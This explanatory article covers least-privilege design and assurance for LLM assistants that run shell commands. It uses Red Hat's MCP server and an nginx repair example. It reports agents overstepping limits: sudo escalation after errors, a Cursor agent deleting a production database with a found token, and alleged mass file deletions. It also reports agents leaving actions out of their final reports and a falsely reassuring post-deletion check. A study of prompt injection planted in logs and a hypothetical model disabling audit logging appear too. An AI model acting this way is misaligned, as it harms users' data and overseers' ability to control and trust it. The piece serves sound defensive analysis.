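# Operations assistants that run shell commands for language models: least-privilege design and assurance

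## What an operations assistant is and how a command reaches the system

An operations assistant is a program that takes system administration commands from a language model and runs them. System administration is the upkeep of computers, such as finding out why a service has stopped, freeing disk space, installing updates, and reading the logs where programs record their activity. Administrators have long done this work by typing commands at a terminal or by writing scripts that run the same commands every night. With an operations assistant, the administrator describes the problem in ordinary language, the model proposes commands, and the assistant runs them and returns the results to the model.

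One such product is the MCP server for Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL), a version of the Linux operating system for business servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and systems. Anthropic released it and in December 2025 donated it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. The MCP server is a program that sits between an AI application and the machines under repair and offers the model a set of tools. Red Hat first published the server as a developer preview and made it generally available with RHEL 10.3, according to Linuxiac's *RHEL 10.3 Released with Linux Kernel 6.12, GCC 16, and Sealed Images*. Linux Adictos' *RHEL 10.3 y 9.9* dates that release to 11 November 2026 and describes how administrators use the server to investigate performance problems, failing services and configuration errors.

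A Red Hat demonstration shows what this work is typically like. Brian Smith, a product manager at the company, asked a model to check the health of one of his machines. The model called several of the server's tools and reported a nearly full disk and a few failing services, including the web server httpd. When Smith asked about the disk, the model found that much of the space was taken up by a 25 GB file in his virtual machine directory and 24 GB in another of his directories. For httpd, it read a file, listed possible causes and wrote repair steps. Smith would have had to carry out those steps himself, because the preview's tools could only read. An optional feature now lets the model write its own scripts, including ones that change the machine. RHEL Lightspeed, the Red Hat project behind the server, still labelled the feature experimental in its documentation, *Guarded Command Execution*,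 in May 2026.

### The path of one command

Suppose an administrator types "nginx will not restart on web-3 and the disk is full; find out why and fix it." Nginx is a web server program, and web-3 is the host, or machine, it runs on. The administrator is the invoking user, meaning the person or service account that sends the assistant a request. At some point the model will probably propose deleting old log files, and that command is a good example to trace.

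The application in which the administrator typed the request sends it to the model, along with a description of each tool the model may call. The model only produces text and cannot open a file on web-3, so it returns a tool call, which is a structured request that gives the name of a tool and its arguments for the surrounding program to act on. In Red Hat's feature, the deletion takes two tool calls. The first carries the script and a plain-language description of it, and the server checks both. If the script passes, the server returns a token, and a second call starts the run. RHEL Lightspeed's *Script Execution* shows that for a read-only script, the second call carries only the token and, for a remote machine, the host's name, so it cannot substitute a different script after the check.

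The policy layer, which is code outside the model, checks each proposed command before it runs and allows, refuses or escalates it. Designs differ. Red Hat's server hands the script to a second model, the "gatekeeper", which compares it with its description and a short policy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design for Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, in which a fixed list allows tools that cannot change anything and a model classifies shell commands. Because a deletion changes the host, Red Hat's server then asks the user for approval, and the user can read the description and, optionally, the exact script. The server would have run a command that only reads a log without asking.

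To run the script on web-3, the MCP server logs in over SSH, the standard encrypted way to run commands on another machine. In Red Hat's *Using the MCP server for RHEL to enable AI assistants*, the administrator supplies a user name and a key for this beforehand. On web-3, a shell, the program that reads command lines and starts the programs they name, starts `rm`, which deletes files. Linux gives every process, or running program, a user ID that identifies the account it runs under and group IDs for that account's groups, which are named sets of accounts with shared rights. The `rm` process inherits its IDs from the shell, which got them from the SSH login. The account in the SSH settings therefore determines what the command may do, regardless of who typed the request.

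`rm` passes the deletion to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which compares the process's user and group numbers with the file permissions. Each file and directory has an owner, a group, and separate read, write and execute permissions for the owner, members of the group and everyone else. To delete a file, a process needs write permission on the directory that contains it. The directory of nginx logs normally belongs to root, the Unix administrator account, which ordinary file permissions do not restrict. The deletion therefore succeeds if the process runs as root and fails with "Permission denied" if it runs under an ordinary account. The administrator's request, the approval and the model's reasons do not affect this check.

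The application receives the command's output, including any error messages, and adds it to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. The model may then propose another command, and the loop repeats. In Claude Code, Anthropic added a further check at this point, a probe that scans the returned text and attaches a warning if it looks like an attempt to redirect the model.

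### What the request on web-3 needs

The request names no commands. An experienced administrator would expect something like the following.

| Task | Typical command | Effect on web-3 | Root? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read disk usage | `df`, `du` | Reads only | No for totals; yes for directories closed to the account |
| Read the nginx log | `tail`, `journalctl` | Reads only | Root, or a group with the right to read logs |
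| Delete old logs | `rm` | Changes the host; no undo | Usually |
| Restart nginx | `systemctl restart nginx` | Changes the host; interrupts the service | Yes, by default |
| Install a package | `dnf install` | Changes the host; the package's own install scripts also run as root | Yes |

A read-only command can still do harm. Log files can contain passwords and customers' addresses, and unless the model runs on web-3, showing it the logs sends that data off the server. An nginx log also contains text that strangers chose, because anyone on the internet can send the server a request and the log records part of it.

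Nearly every row in the last column includes something that requires root, and the quickest way to make the assistant useful is to log it in as root. An administrator could instead put the account in a log-reading group and use sudo, the Unix program that runs a command as another user if its rules file permits, only for the restart. That takes more work, but it follows the principle of least privilege, which is half a century old.

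### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, least privilege, says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder argued mainly that a program with few rights can do little damage when it goes wrong by accident. They added that having fewer privileged programs means fewer unintended interactions between them and fewer programs to audit after a misuse. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) restates the rule for language models and makes its time limit explicit, so that any extra right lapses as soon as the action that needed it is over. On web-3, the right to restart nginx would last only as long as the restart.

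Two of the other principles apply directly to the policy layer. Fail-safe defaults means that the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in a list of permitted actions tends to block something legitimate, which users soon report, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions tends to let something through unnoticed in normal use. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access, and that designers should be skeptical of any scheme that remembers the result of an earlier check. Saltzer and Schroeder did not consider these principles absolute, but they treated a violation as a sign of possible trouble and a reason to review the design.

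Least privilege limits how much authority a program has. Whose purposes that authority serves is a separate problem. Hardy (1988) called *The Confused Deputy*, the standard account of this problem, a "nearly true story". Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, kept a compiler in a system directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write to that directory, which also held the billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

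Hardy rejected the obvious fixes. Checking for that one file name would miss the other sensitive files in the directory, and banning the whole directory would block users with legitimate access to it. The output code was correct when written and became wrong later, when the company granted the new right. He concluded that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, and could not mark which of the two a given write relied on. He favoured capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and authorise its use. A user who names an output file this way must also hand over the right to write to it.

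Ordinary shell commands such as `rm` get file names from their arguments, but their authority to act on those files comes from the account they run under. Suppose the assistant takes requests from a company chat channel and runs under an account that may delete anything in the log directories. If a developer whose own account can't touch those files asks for a clean-up, the kernel checks the assistant's account and allows the deletion. The assistant is then a confused deputy, a program that someone leads into using its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks it.

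### Why a model is harder to confine than a script

A nightly clean-up script is easy to confine. A reviewer reads it, sees that it deletes files older than thirty days from one directory, and gives its account rights over that directory only. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with phone apps. An Android developer picks permissions from a set list for a program with a fixed purpose, and an analyst can inspect the code to see whether it needs them. A language model in effect writes a new program for each task, so there is no fixed code to inspect, and the rights it needs depend on a sentence in ordinary language. In the paper's example, the task "comment on GitLab issue 745" requires write access to one comment box, but if the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the required permissions change.

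The request on web-3 is harder to handle because the rights it needs change partway through. "Find out why" requires only read access, but "fix it" requires a change that depends on what the assistant finds. If the full disk is keeping nginx from starting, the assistant can delete files and restart nginx, but if a module is missing, it has to install a package. Nobody can list the commands in advance, and a shell accepts an unlimited number of them, since commands can be combined and can write and run new scripts.

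The model is also probabilistic, so the same prompt can produce different commands on different runs. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that this makes the model a poor guard over itself, because if it refuses forbidden access 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% of cases where it fails. They doubt that anyone can build provable defences on such a component, and want deterministic code and operating-system mechanisms outside the model to enforce the limits.

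This seems right, though it applies less to some designs than to others. If a server offers only fixed tools, as Red Hat's does by default, a reviewer can read the list of possible actions. Even with free-form commands, an administrator can list the directories and services on web-3 and the network addresses it may contact. Kernel permissions attach to files and accounts, so nobody has to predict the commands for them to work. But they cannot determine which rights today's task should have.

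### Four ways a dangerous command comes about

Anthropic's engineers distinguish four reasons a model might take a dangerous action. They had programming in mind, but the same division applies to web-3.

The first is overeager help, in which the model understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. For example, a model told to free disk space might find that the largest files are last month's database backups and propose deleting them. Anthropic's engineers call this tricky to catch because the action looks like reasonable problem-solving.

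An honest mistake is a misjudgement of what an action will affect. For example, the log directory on web-3 might be a network share that web-1 and web-2 also write to, so a clean-up meant for one host would delete the logs of all three.

Prompt injection happens when a model treats text in the data it reads as an instruction and follows it. The nginx log is an obvious route on web-3. A stranger sends the web server a request containing a sentence addressed to AI assistants, and the log records it. The model reads the log to find the fault, then proposes installing a package the stranger chose. This is also Hardy's confused deputy problem, since the model is a deputy that follows instructions from anyone who can add text to what it reads.

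The remaining cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. For example, during the nginx repair, a model might switch off the host's audit log, which the repair doesn't require, so that its later commands leave no trace. Anthropic's engineers wrote in their description of auto mode that they did not see this in practice, though they test each new model for it.

They defend against all four cases in the same way, by blocking the action, and a file permission also works regardless of the cause. If the assistant's account cannot write to the backup directory, the backups survive whether the model is overeager or hijacked. It is harder to limit rights that the task needs. An account that can delete old nginx logs can usually also delete the newest one, which may show why nginx will not start.

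## How agents with shell access cause damage

On web-3, the assistant will probably get a "Permission denied" error before it finds out why nginx will not start. In *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), Jha, Triedman and colleagues at Cornell University studied what agents do after errors of this kind. An agent is a model together with the program that runs its tool calls in a loop, so an operations assistant is one kind of agent. The researchers gave agents harmless tasks with no attacker involved, blocked each task with an ordinary error, and recorded what happened next. They use "accidental meltdown" to mean unsafe or harmful behaviour that follows a harmless error.

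### What agents do after an ordinary error

The researchers ran each agent in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, where they could fake file system and network errors. They used seven scenarios. The last column covers 1,920 runs and excludes a pilot of 80.

| Scenario | Request | Error | Runs with unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| File not found | Summarise a local file | The file does not exist | 81% of 180 |
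| Missing dependency | Run a Python script | Something the script needs does not exist | 11% of 180 |
| Permission denied | Summarise a local file | The account may not read it, but sudo works without a password | 80% of 180 |
| Protected file | Report one value from a file | Reading it requires elevated privileges | 89% of 180 |
| 404 | Analyse a file at a web address | The server reports that it does not exist | 70% of 840 |
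| Partial retrieval | Report details from a web page | The page arrives without those details | 14% of 180 |
| Rate limit | Analyse a file at a web address | The server reports too many requests | 92% of 180 |

Most of the detailed results come from OpenAI's GPT-5, which the researchers ran in four agent programs: Claw Code, OpenAI's Codex, HAL Generalist Agent and Magentic-One. Each program ran each scenario 18 times, and the 404 scenario 120 times. The researchers also did smaller sets of runs with five other OpenAI models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.20. The pilot tested Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Codex, Claw Code and Claude Code had full access to the shell and the file system, which the researchers believe is how many people run them.

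A model did most of the grading. It sorted the actions in each run into 13 kinds of behaviour, which the researchers had defined after expert review, and rated each as low, medium or high in severity. In 1,297 of the 2,000 runs with errors (65%), it found at least one behaviour of medium or high severity. The agents disclosed only 51% of these behaviours in their final reports to the user. Some of the undisclosed behaviours were plans or failed attempts, but the agents also left out 41% of the behaviours they had successfully carried out. An administrator who reads only the assistant's final report would miss many of these behaviours, so the record of what ran on web-3 has to come from outside the model.

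Experts agreed with the grading model's choice of behaviour in 96.5% of the cases they checked and with its severity rating in 89%. In 406 successful runs without an error, it flagged one medium-severity behaviour and no high-severity ones, so it doesn't seem to flag ordinary work. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also identified a meltdown in only 82% of 150 runs that the first had flagged. If that share held for all flagged runs, about 53% of runs would still have a meltdown.

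Privilege escalation, the behaviour closest to system administration, here means using or trying to use higher rights to reach a protected resource. These are the numbers of GPT-5 runs, out of 18 per scenario, in which the grader found privilege escalation.

| Agent program | Permission denied | Protected file |
|---|---|---|
| Claw Code | 1 | 10 |
| Codex | 6 | 11 |
| HAL Generalist Agent | 1 | 7 |
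| Magentic-One | 14 | 16 |

That makes 66 of 144 runs. The counts include plans and probes, such as using sudo to list what the account may do, so they do not mean that 66 agents read a file as root. With 18 runs per cell, the difference between 10 and 11 could easily be chance, but the difference between 1 and 14 is too large for that. Since the model was the same throughout, the larger difference must come from the surrounding program. Magentic-One also accounted for 10 of the 13 runs in which an agent changed, or tried to change, access controls such as file permissions.

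These agents tried sudo without asking the user, and the model had no way to tell whether someone had granted that right for this purpose or had carelessly left it in place. One could still object that the agents did nothing wrong, since the user asked for the contents of a file and whoever set up the machine had allowed sudo without a password. I think the objection has some force, because the grading rules count any attempt at elevation as at least medium, and using sudo is often part of the job on a real server.

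In one run, GPT-5.4 had to report a value from a file that only root could read. After being denied access, it searched the workspace, read the log of past sudo commands, and found that it could run anything as root. It then printed its environment variables, the settings that a process inherits when it starts, which contained both the value and the researchers' OpenAI key. Jha and colleagues write that the agent used its sudo rights for this last step, but the command in their printed transcript does not use sudo. If the transcript is right, a stricter sudo rule would have protected the file but still left the key exposed.

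In the pilot, switching on Claude Code's goal mode, which keeps the agent working until it reaches a goal, raised the number of behaviours rated medium or high from 39 to 52. One agent had stopped at what it took to be a network block. The goal mode made it continue, and it got around the block and saved the method in a memory file that later sessions could read. Its final answer mentioned the bypass but not the memory file.

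Ending every run after a fixed number of steps is a poor countermeasure, even though runs with meltdowns were longer on average. A limit of ten steps would have prevented 20% of the meltdowns and cut short 11% of the successful error-free runs, while a limit of three would have prevented 70% and cut short half. Better models may not help either. Among OpenAI's models, five of the 13 behaviours became more common with each newer or larger model, though privilege escalation was not one of the five.

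The study does not measure how often this happens in real work, because the researchers planted an error in every run that counts towards the 65%. The figure also depends on which errors they chose. The 404 scenario supplied 840 of the 1,920 runs in the first table, and the rates range from 11% to 92%. None of the tasks involved repairing a server, nobody was available to answer questions during a run, and the researchers did not test a separate policy layer. They call their results a lower bound on what can occur, which is fair for the variety of behaviours but not for how often they occur.

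### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which makes reservation and customer-record software for car rental firms, lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's page *Railway API*. The page says an AI agent "reportedly" caused the loss. The founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

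According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in staging, the company's test environment, when it found credentials that did not match. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed an API token, a string that identifies a program to a service much as a password identifies a person, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he did not know it could also delete volumes.

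The agent then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume that held the production database. Railway's API did not require confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The backups were stored on the same volume and were deleted too, leaving him with a copy three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, but their bookings no longer existed.

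In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, confirmed that the agent used a token it found on the user's machine to delete a production volume, and that the API carried out the deletion immediately with no way to undo it. A Railway employee described this as the API's normal behavior in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, about a volume deleted on 13 April. Railway has since added a delay.

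The two accounts differ on the token and the backups. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed and this one had the broadest scope, though he concedes that the choice was not obvious when creating a token. He also says that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware also reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Crane's account predates the recovery, so its description of permanent loss is out of date.

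The rest of the account, which covers the staging task, the mismatch, and the agent's instructions, relies on Crane. He later asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and its reply listed the rules it had broken. The reply is weak evidence of a motive, since a model asked to explain a disaster will write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what produced the command. One detail can be checked, however. The reply quotes a rule forbidding destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of source code, unless the user asks for them. The agent deleted the volume through a web API rather than with git, so the rule, read literally, did not cover the deletion.

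A better-worded rule might have helped, but it would still have been text for the model to read, and it could not have blocked a request that broke it. Crane drew the same conclusion: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." He wants the API and the token system to enforce the limits.

### Later deletions

Several similar reports followed in the second half of 2026. Most rely on one person's account, and the two below are best read as allegations.

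Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) relays a developer's post on Reddit. The last of eleven repair tasks he had given Claude Code was to rebuild a test copy of his files. To clear the old copy, the agent deleted everything in it. But 614 of its folders were Windows junctions, which look like folders but point elsewhere on the disk, in this case to his working files. In 103 seconds the agent allegedly deleted 48,218 files it should have kept, along with about 7,300 it was meant to delete. It also damaged the local Git data from which he might have restored them. Something similar can happen on Linux, where `rm -r` removes a symbolic link without touching its target but does descend into a mounted directory, such as a network share inside the log directory on web-3.

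*ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (CNews, 2026) reports the other case, which a Windows user described on GitHub. Claude Code had started helper agents for a data analysis, and one of them began cleaning up temporary files without being asked. Because of an error in its command, it allegedly deleted 116 GB of personal files and projects over 50 minutes. When the user tried to stop it, he received a message that the task had stopped, but the deletion continued. Claude Code then checked that the main folders still existed and concluded that there was no damage, although the folders were empty.

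If the report is accurate, this is the more instructive of the two for an operations assistant. Stopping the conversation with a model does not necessarily stop a process the model has started, so the stop button has to stop the process as well. The check afterwards was useless because it tested for the wrong thing. The equivalent mistake on web-3 would be to confirm that the log directory exists.

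The cause of a third incident is uncertain. Sources told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to a production server had erased the finished edit of a television season. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. In both accounts, a backup also failed. In another case, Claude deleted the law professor William Baude's syllabus and lecture notes during a page-numbering task, but he recovered them from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

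### Instructions hidden in logs and monitoring data

In all these cases the agent went wrong without an adversary. But strangers can also inject prompts through the nginx log on web-3. The entry for a failed request includes the address the visitor asked for, and may include the user name they typed or the page they claim to have come from.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested how far an outsider could get by planting text in the data an operations agent reads. AIOps is short for AI for IT operations. Their attacker has no account on the system, doesn't know which model it uses, and can only send requests to its public pages. Some requests cause errors that carry the attacker's text into the telemetry (the logs, measurements and request traces that describe the system's state). Enough errors also raise an alert, which gives the attacker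 some influence over when the agent starts reading.

The text gives a false but plausible cause for the errors and suggests a repair that would leave the system open to attack. The researchers tried three harmful repairs: adding an untrusted source of software packages, going back to a version with known security holes, and weakening a configuration. They tested each repair on three demonstration applications with two agent designs and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The agents proposed or carried out the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 trials. The researchers used a model to judge success and found no errors in the 20 or so verdicts they checked by hand.

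For comparison, ten standard prompt injections went through the same channel, and none worked. In more than half of those runs, the agent recognised the text as malicious. So the models had some resistance to text that gives orders, but much less to text that explains a fault, which is what a troubleshooting agent is looking for. Three existing prompt injection detectors also did poorly against text that explains a fault.

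The 90% figure may overstate the risk. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are now old models, and Pasquini and colleagues found their more advanced set-ups harder to fool, though the attack still succeeded in 82% of trials with GPT-4.1 and the stronger agent design. They also counted a proposed repair as a success, even though a person who has to carry it out may refuse. But they designed the false repairs to look like ordinary ones, so that person may not notice anything wrong.

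Their defence, AIOpsShield, removes outsiders' text before it reaches the model. Before the agent goes into service, the tool sends a harmless marker through the application's public pages and checks where it appears in the telemetry. It then records in templates which fields an outsider can fill. Once the agent is running, the tool replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels such as "User#12". The same content always gets the same label, so the agent can still link forty errors to one visitor. Administrators keep the original logs. With the defence in place, none of the repeated attacks succeeded, and the agents did their normal work about as well as before.

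Outsiders' text still gets through if the tool never visited a page during set-up or if no template matches a log format. I expect every new release of the application to raise this problem again. The method also assumes that outsiders' text rarely matters for a diagnosis, which is probably true when a disk is full but less so when one odd web address crashes the server.

Later work adopts this premise. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), on agents that investigate break-ins, separates the fields that a cloud provider fills in from the text that an intruder can choose. Its prototype applies this separation only when it selects the values that guide the next search.

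### Causes and missing safeguards

Sorted by the four causes (overeager help, honest mistake, prompt injection and a misaligned model), the cases look like this.

| Case | Likely cause | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation after a refused read | Overeager help | A sudo rule limited to the task |
| PocketOS | Overeager help, then an honest mistake about what the volume held | A token limited to domains; confirmation or undo in the API |
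| 48,218 files (alleged) | Honest mistake about where folders led | Write access to the test copy only; a backup elsewhere |
| 116 GB (alleged) | Overeager clean-up, then a faulty command | Write access to temporary files only; a stop that ends the process |
| False diagnosis in telemetry | Prompt injection | Removal of outsiders' text; a fixed list of package sources |

All of these cases can be explained without assuming that the model was misaligned, but misalignment would not always be visible in a transcript. For example, the PocketOS agent looked for a credential that nobody had given it, and an agent with a goal of its own might have done the same.

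Giving the agent an account or token that can't perform the damaging action would prevent the damage in the first four rows. This helps less in the last row, because the agent may need permission to install packages to repair web-3.

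## Fixed tools or free commands

The tool interface determines which commands the model can ask for, and account permissions determine whether those commands succeed on web-3. Designers have three main options for the interface: a fixed tool whose parameters each have a type, such as a whole number; a program name with a list of arguments; or a free script that a shell runs. The table shows how the model would ask to restart nginx with each option. Each request would also name the host, web-3.

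| | Fixed tool | Program and argument list | Free script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | `restart_service("nginx")` | `["systemctl", "restart", "nginx"]` | `nginx -t && systemctl restart nginx` |
| What the model supplies | A service name | The program and every argument | The whole text |
| What the code can check | The name, against a list of services | The program and each argument, against rules | Little, unless it parses the script or asks another model to judge it |
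| What a wrong or hijacked model could still do | Restart nginx at a bad moment, or repeatedly | Use a permitted program in a way nobody foresaw | Anything the account may do |

In the fixed tool, the programmer has already written `systemctl restart`, and the model only fills in the service name. With an argument list, the model could replace `restart` with `stop`, or `nginx` with the firewall service, unless a rule forbids it. The script has the advantage of testing the nginx configuration first and restarting the service only if the test succeeds. An argument list would need two calls to do this, and a fixed tool does it only if its programmer included the test.

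KodeKloud's *Least Privilege for AI Agents, Securing kubectl, Terraform, and Cloud CLIs*, a guide from an IT training company, compares the two extremes for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a cluster of machines. One tool accepts any text, puts `kubectl` (the Kubernetes command-line program) in front of it and passes the line to a shell. The other can only restart a deployment (a set of identical containers) in permitted parts of the cluster. KodeKloud warns that the first tool gives the model every right in the Kubernetes credentials. The model can also use it to run programs other than `kubectl`, because a shell accepts several commands on one line, so the prefix restricts very little.

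### Why an argument list avoids the shell

To start a program, a Linux process gives the kernel the program's path and a list of text strings, called arguments. The kernel copies these strings to the new program without interpreting them. A shell, by contrast, starts with a line of text. It splits the line at spaces, expands `*` into file names, and separates commands at semicolons. It then passes the resulting arguments to the kernel.

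Suppose the model takes a service name from a log entry that a stranger wrote, and the name contains a semicolon followed by a second command. If the assistant pastes the name into a shell command, the shell runs the second command too. If the assistant instead passes the program name and its arguments directly to the kernel as a list, `systemctl` receives the whole text as one service name and reports that no such service exists.

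The receiving program still interprets its arguments. Most Linux programs treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option, and an option can change where a program writes or what else it starts. A designer can reject values that begin with a hyphen or put `--` before them, which many programs treat as the end of the options. A valid argument can also name the wrong file. Some programs, including Python, run code that they receive as an argument, so permitting one of them again lets the model run scripts it writes itself. KodeKloud's restart tool uses an argument list and checks which part of the cluster it is given, but it doesn't check the deployment's name, so a reviewer should examine how that name is handled first.

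Glama's *Linux Shell Command Executor MCP*, a directory entry for a small open-source server, describes a version of the middle design. The model sends one line, and the server splits it into arguments and checks the program's name against an allowlist. According to the entry, splitting prevents both injection and path traversal (reaching files outside the intended directory). Splitting helps against injection if the server then starts the program without a shell, but it doesn't prevent path traversal, because a path to the wrong file is still a single argument. The server also checks only the last part of the program's path. A safer design looks up the permitted name and starts the program from a fixed full path.

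Running a command on another machine over SSH reintroduces the shell. The SSH protocol carries each command as a single string, as Tucker (2020) showed by quoting the standard in *Why are the arguments supplied for the command run through ssh interpreted*. According to Stuge (2023), in *command [argument ...] in ssh(1)*, the SSH server on the remote machine passes that string to the user's shell. In a harmless example from Debian's *shell-quote*, `ssh host touch 'hi there'` should create one file but creates two, `hi` and `there`. An assistant that keeps its commands as lists therefore has to quote every argument so that the shell on web-3 rebuilds the same list. Tests on the administrator's own machine won't reveal a missing quote.

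Another solution is to have the SSH server start the same program for every request and let that program split the command. Blender's *ssh-exec*, a script in the 3D graphics project's code repository, works this way. It reads the requested command from an environment variable and splits it without a shell. Its programmers also chose not to accept the usual built-in options there, explaining in a comment that remote clients should not be able to use them.

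### Red Hat's fixed tools

Stacklok, a company with a registry of MCP servers, lists 19 fixed tools for Red Hat's server, including `get_disk_usage`, `get_service_status`, `get_service_logs` and `read_file`. On web-3, these tools could show that the disk is full and probably why nginx failed, but none could restart nginx.

The source code keeps the commands behind these tools in one collection. RHEL Lightspeed's *Commands* shows that each entry is an argument list with placeholders. For process number 1234, the code turns `("ps", "-p", "{pid}")` into `("ps", "-p", "1234")`, and it stops with an error if a value is missing. A reviewer can find out which programs the fixed tools may start by reading the whole collection. For remote hosts, the reviewer also has to check the function that sends the list over SSH, because that function has to quote the arguments.

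Some parameters are stricter than others. According to RHEL Lightspeed's *Service Tools*, `get_service_logs` accepts a number of lines from 1 to 10,000 and uses 50 if the model gives none. The service name can be any text, and its description gives six examples but does not restrict the model to them. A tester can cover the number with a few values on either side of the limits. Testing the name takes more thought, with cases such as a service that does not exist, a name with a space, and a name that begins with a hyphen. A stricter server could check the name against the services installed on the host.

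Administrators can also set an allowlist of log files. For web-3, the list would have to include the nginx log, which Red Hat's sample omits. A tester should then try to open an excluded log with the general `read_file` tool, because access gaps commonly arise when two tools reach the same file under different rules.

The main benefit of fixed tools is that someone can list every kind of action the model can request and test each one before the server goes into use. This is practical with 19 tools that take a few parameters each.

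### A fault the fixed tools missed

Red Hat says its fixed tools set strong boundaries but can keep a model from finding the root cause of a complex fault. Administrators often have to try things during a diagnosis, such as restarting a service or changing a setting. This is why the company added the optional script tools.

In Brian Smith's demonstration of the new script tools, users could not create files in a directory called `/app1` and got a message that it was out of space, but the fixed disk tool showed 9.7 GB free. The model then used the script tools to run `df -i`, which counts inodes, the records that a file system keeps for each file and directory. All 12,583,104 were in use. A second script, with a loop, traced about 12.5 million of them to one subdirectory. Smith did not know whether he could delete those files, so he asked the model to raise the share of the disk available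 for inodes by five percentage points. The model read the manual page, found the current value of 30%, and set it to 35% after Smith approved the command.

The fixed disk tool would also have missed this fault on web-3, which an administrator might describe as "the disk is full". But the case supports free scripts less strongly than it appears to, because RHEL Lightspeed could add `df -i` as another fixed tool. An argument list would also have been enough, since `du --inodes` can count inodes by directory without a loop and a single command changes the setting. Still, nobody can add a tool for every such fault in advance, so with fixed tools, an administrator who meets a new fault has to finish the diagnosis by hand and wait for a later version to add the tool. That seems acceptable for a web server with an experienced administrator nearby, but less so for a small company at night.

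### When a narrow and a broad tool are both available

The server's toolset setting can be `fixed`, `run_script`, or `both`. RHEL Lightspeed advises that `both` may work no better than scripts alone, because scripts can do everything the fixed tools can and the longer list of tools may confuse the model. With `both`, the fixed tools also no longer limit what the model can do, since it can run a script instead, so any reduction in risk depends on which tool it picks.

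In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured what they call over-privileged tool selection, in which an agent uses a tool with more rights before ruling out one with fewer. Their benchmark has 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task, three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones. Two models and then two human reviewers checked that any of the six tools can complete the task, so an agent never needs a high-privilege one.

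The first call to each low-privilege tool fails with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as "service unavailable", and a second call succeeds. The high-privilege tools always work. An agent has five turns, and the researchers count a scenario against it if it uses a high-privilege tool while it has a low-privilege one left to try. In one scenario, a user asked for a higher request limit on a service in a test environment. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, called an administrator override as its first action, although three tools limited to the test environment were available.

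Six of the eleven models in the main comparison did something like this in more than 30% of scenarios. The table gives the rates for infrastructure tasks, the group closest to server repair, and for scenarios where the high-privilege tools use root or administrator rights.

| Model | Infrastructure tasks | Root or administrator rights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.3% | 83.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 53.6% | 51.8% |
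| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 51.8% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 46.4% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 42.9% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 37.5% | 42.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.1% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.6% | 27.3% |
| GLM-5 | 16.1% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 7.1% | 3.6% |

The better models turned to high-privilege tools more often after low-privilege tools failed. GPT-5.2 used a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Jha and colleagues saw similar behavior when they blocked agents with ordinary errors.

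The rates probably don't carry over to a real server. An agent that tries two narrow tools without success and then picks a broad one makes a fairly mild mistake, but it counts the same as an agent that starts with the broad one. The researchers also kept words such as "dangerous" and "emergency" out of the tool descriptions, which a careful designer would include. Newer models have since overtaken most of the eleven. The differences between models are more informative, because all faced the same scenarios.

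Yang and colleagues tried three remedies. In one, they added a paragraph to the system prompt instructing the agent to prefer tools with minimal rights and to retry at the same level before escalating. This lowered the rate at which the agent chose over-privileged tools, but the effect weakened once the narrow tools started to fail. Another was existing safety training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. It made two small models far more likely to refuse, but the rate of choosing over-privileged tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other.

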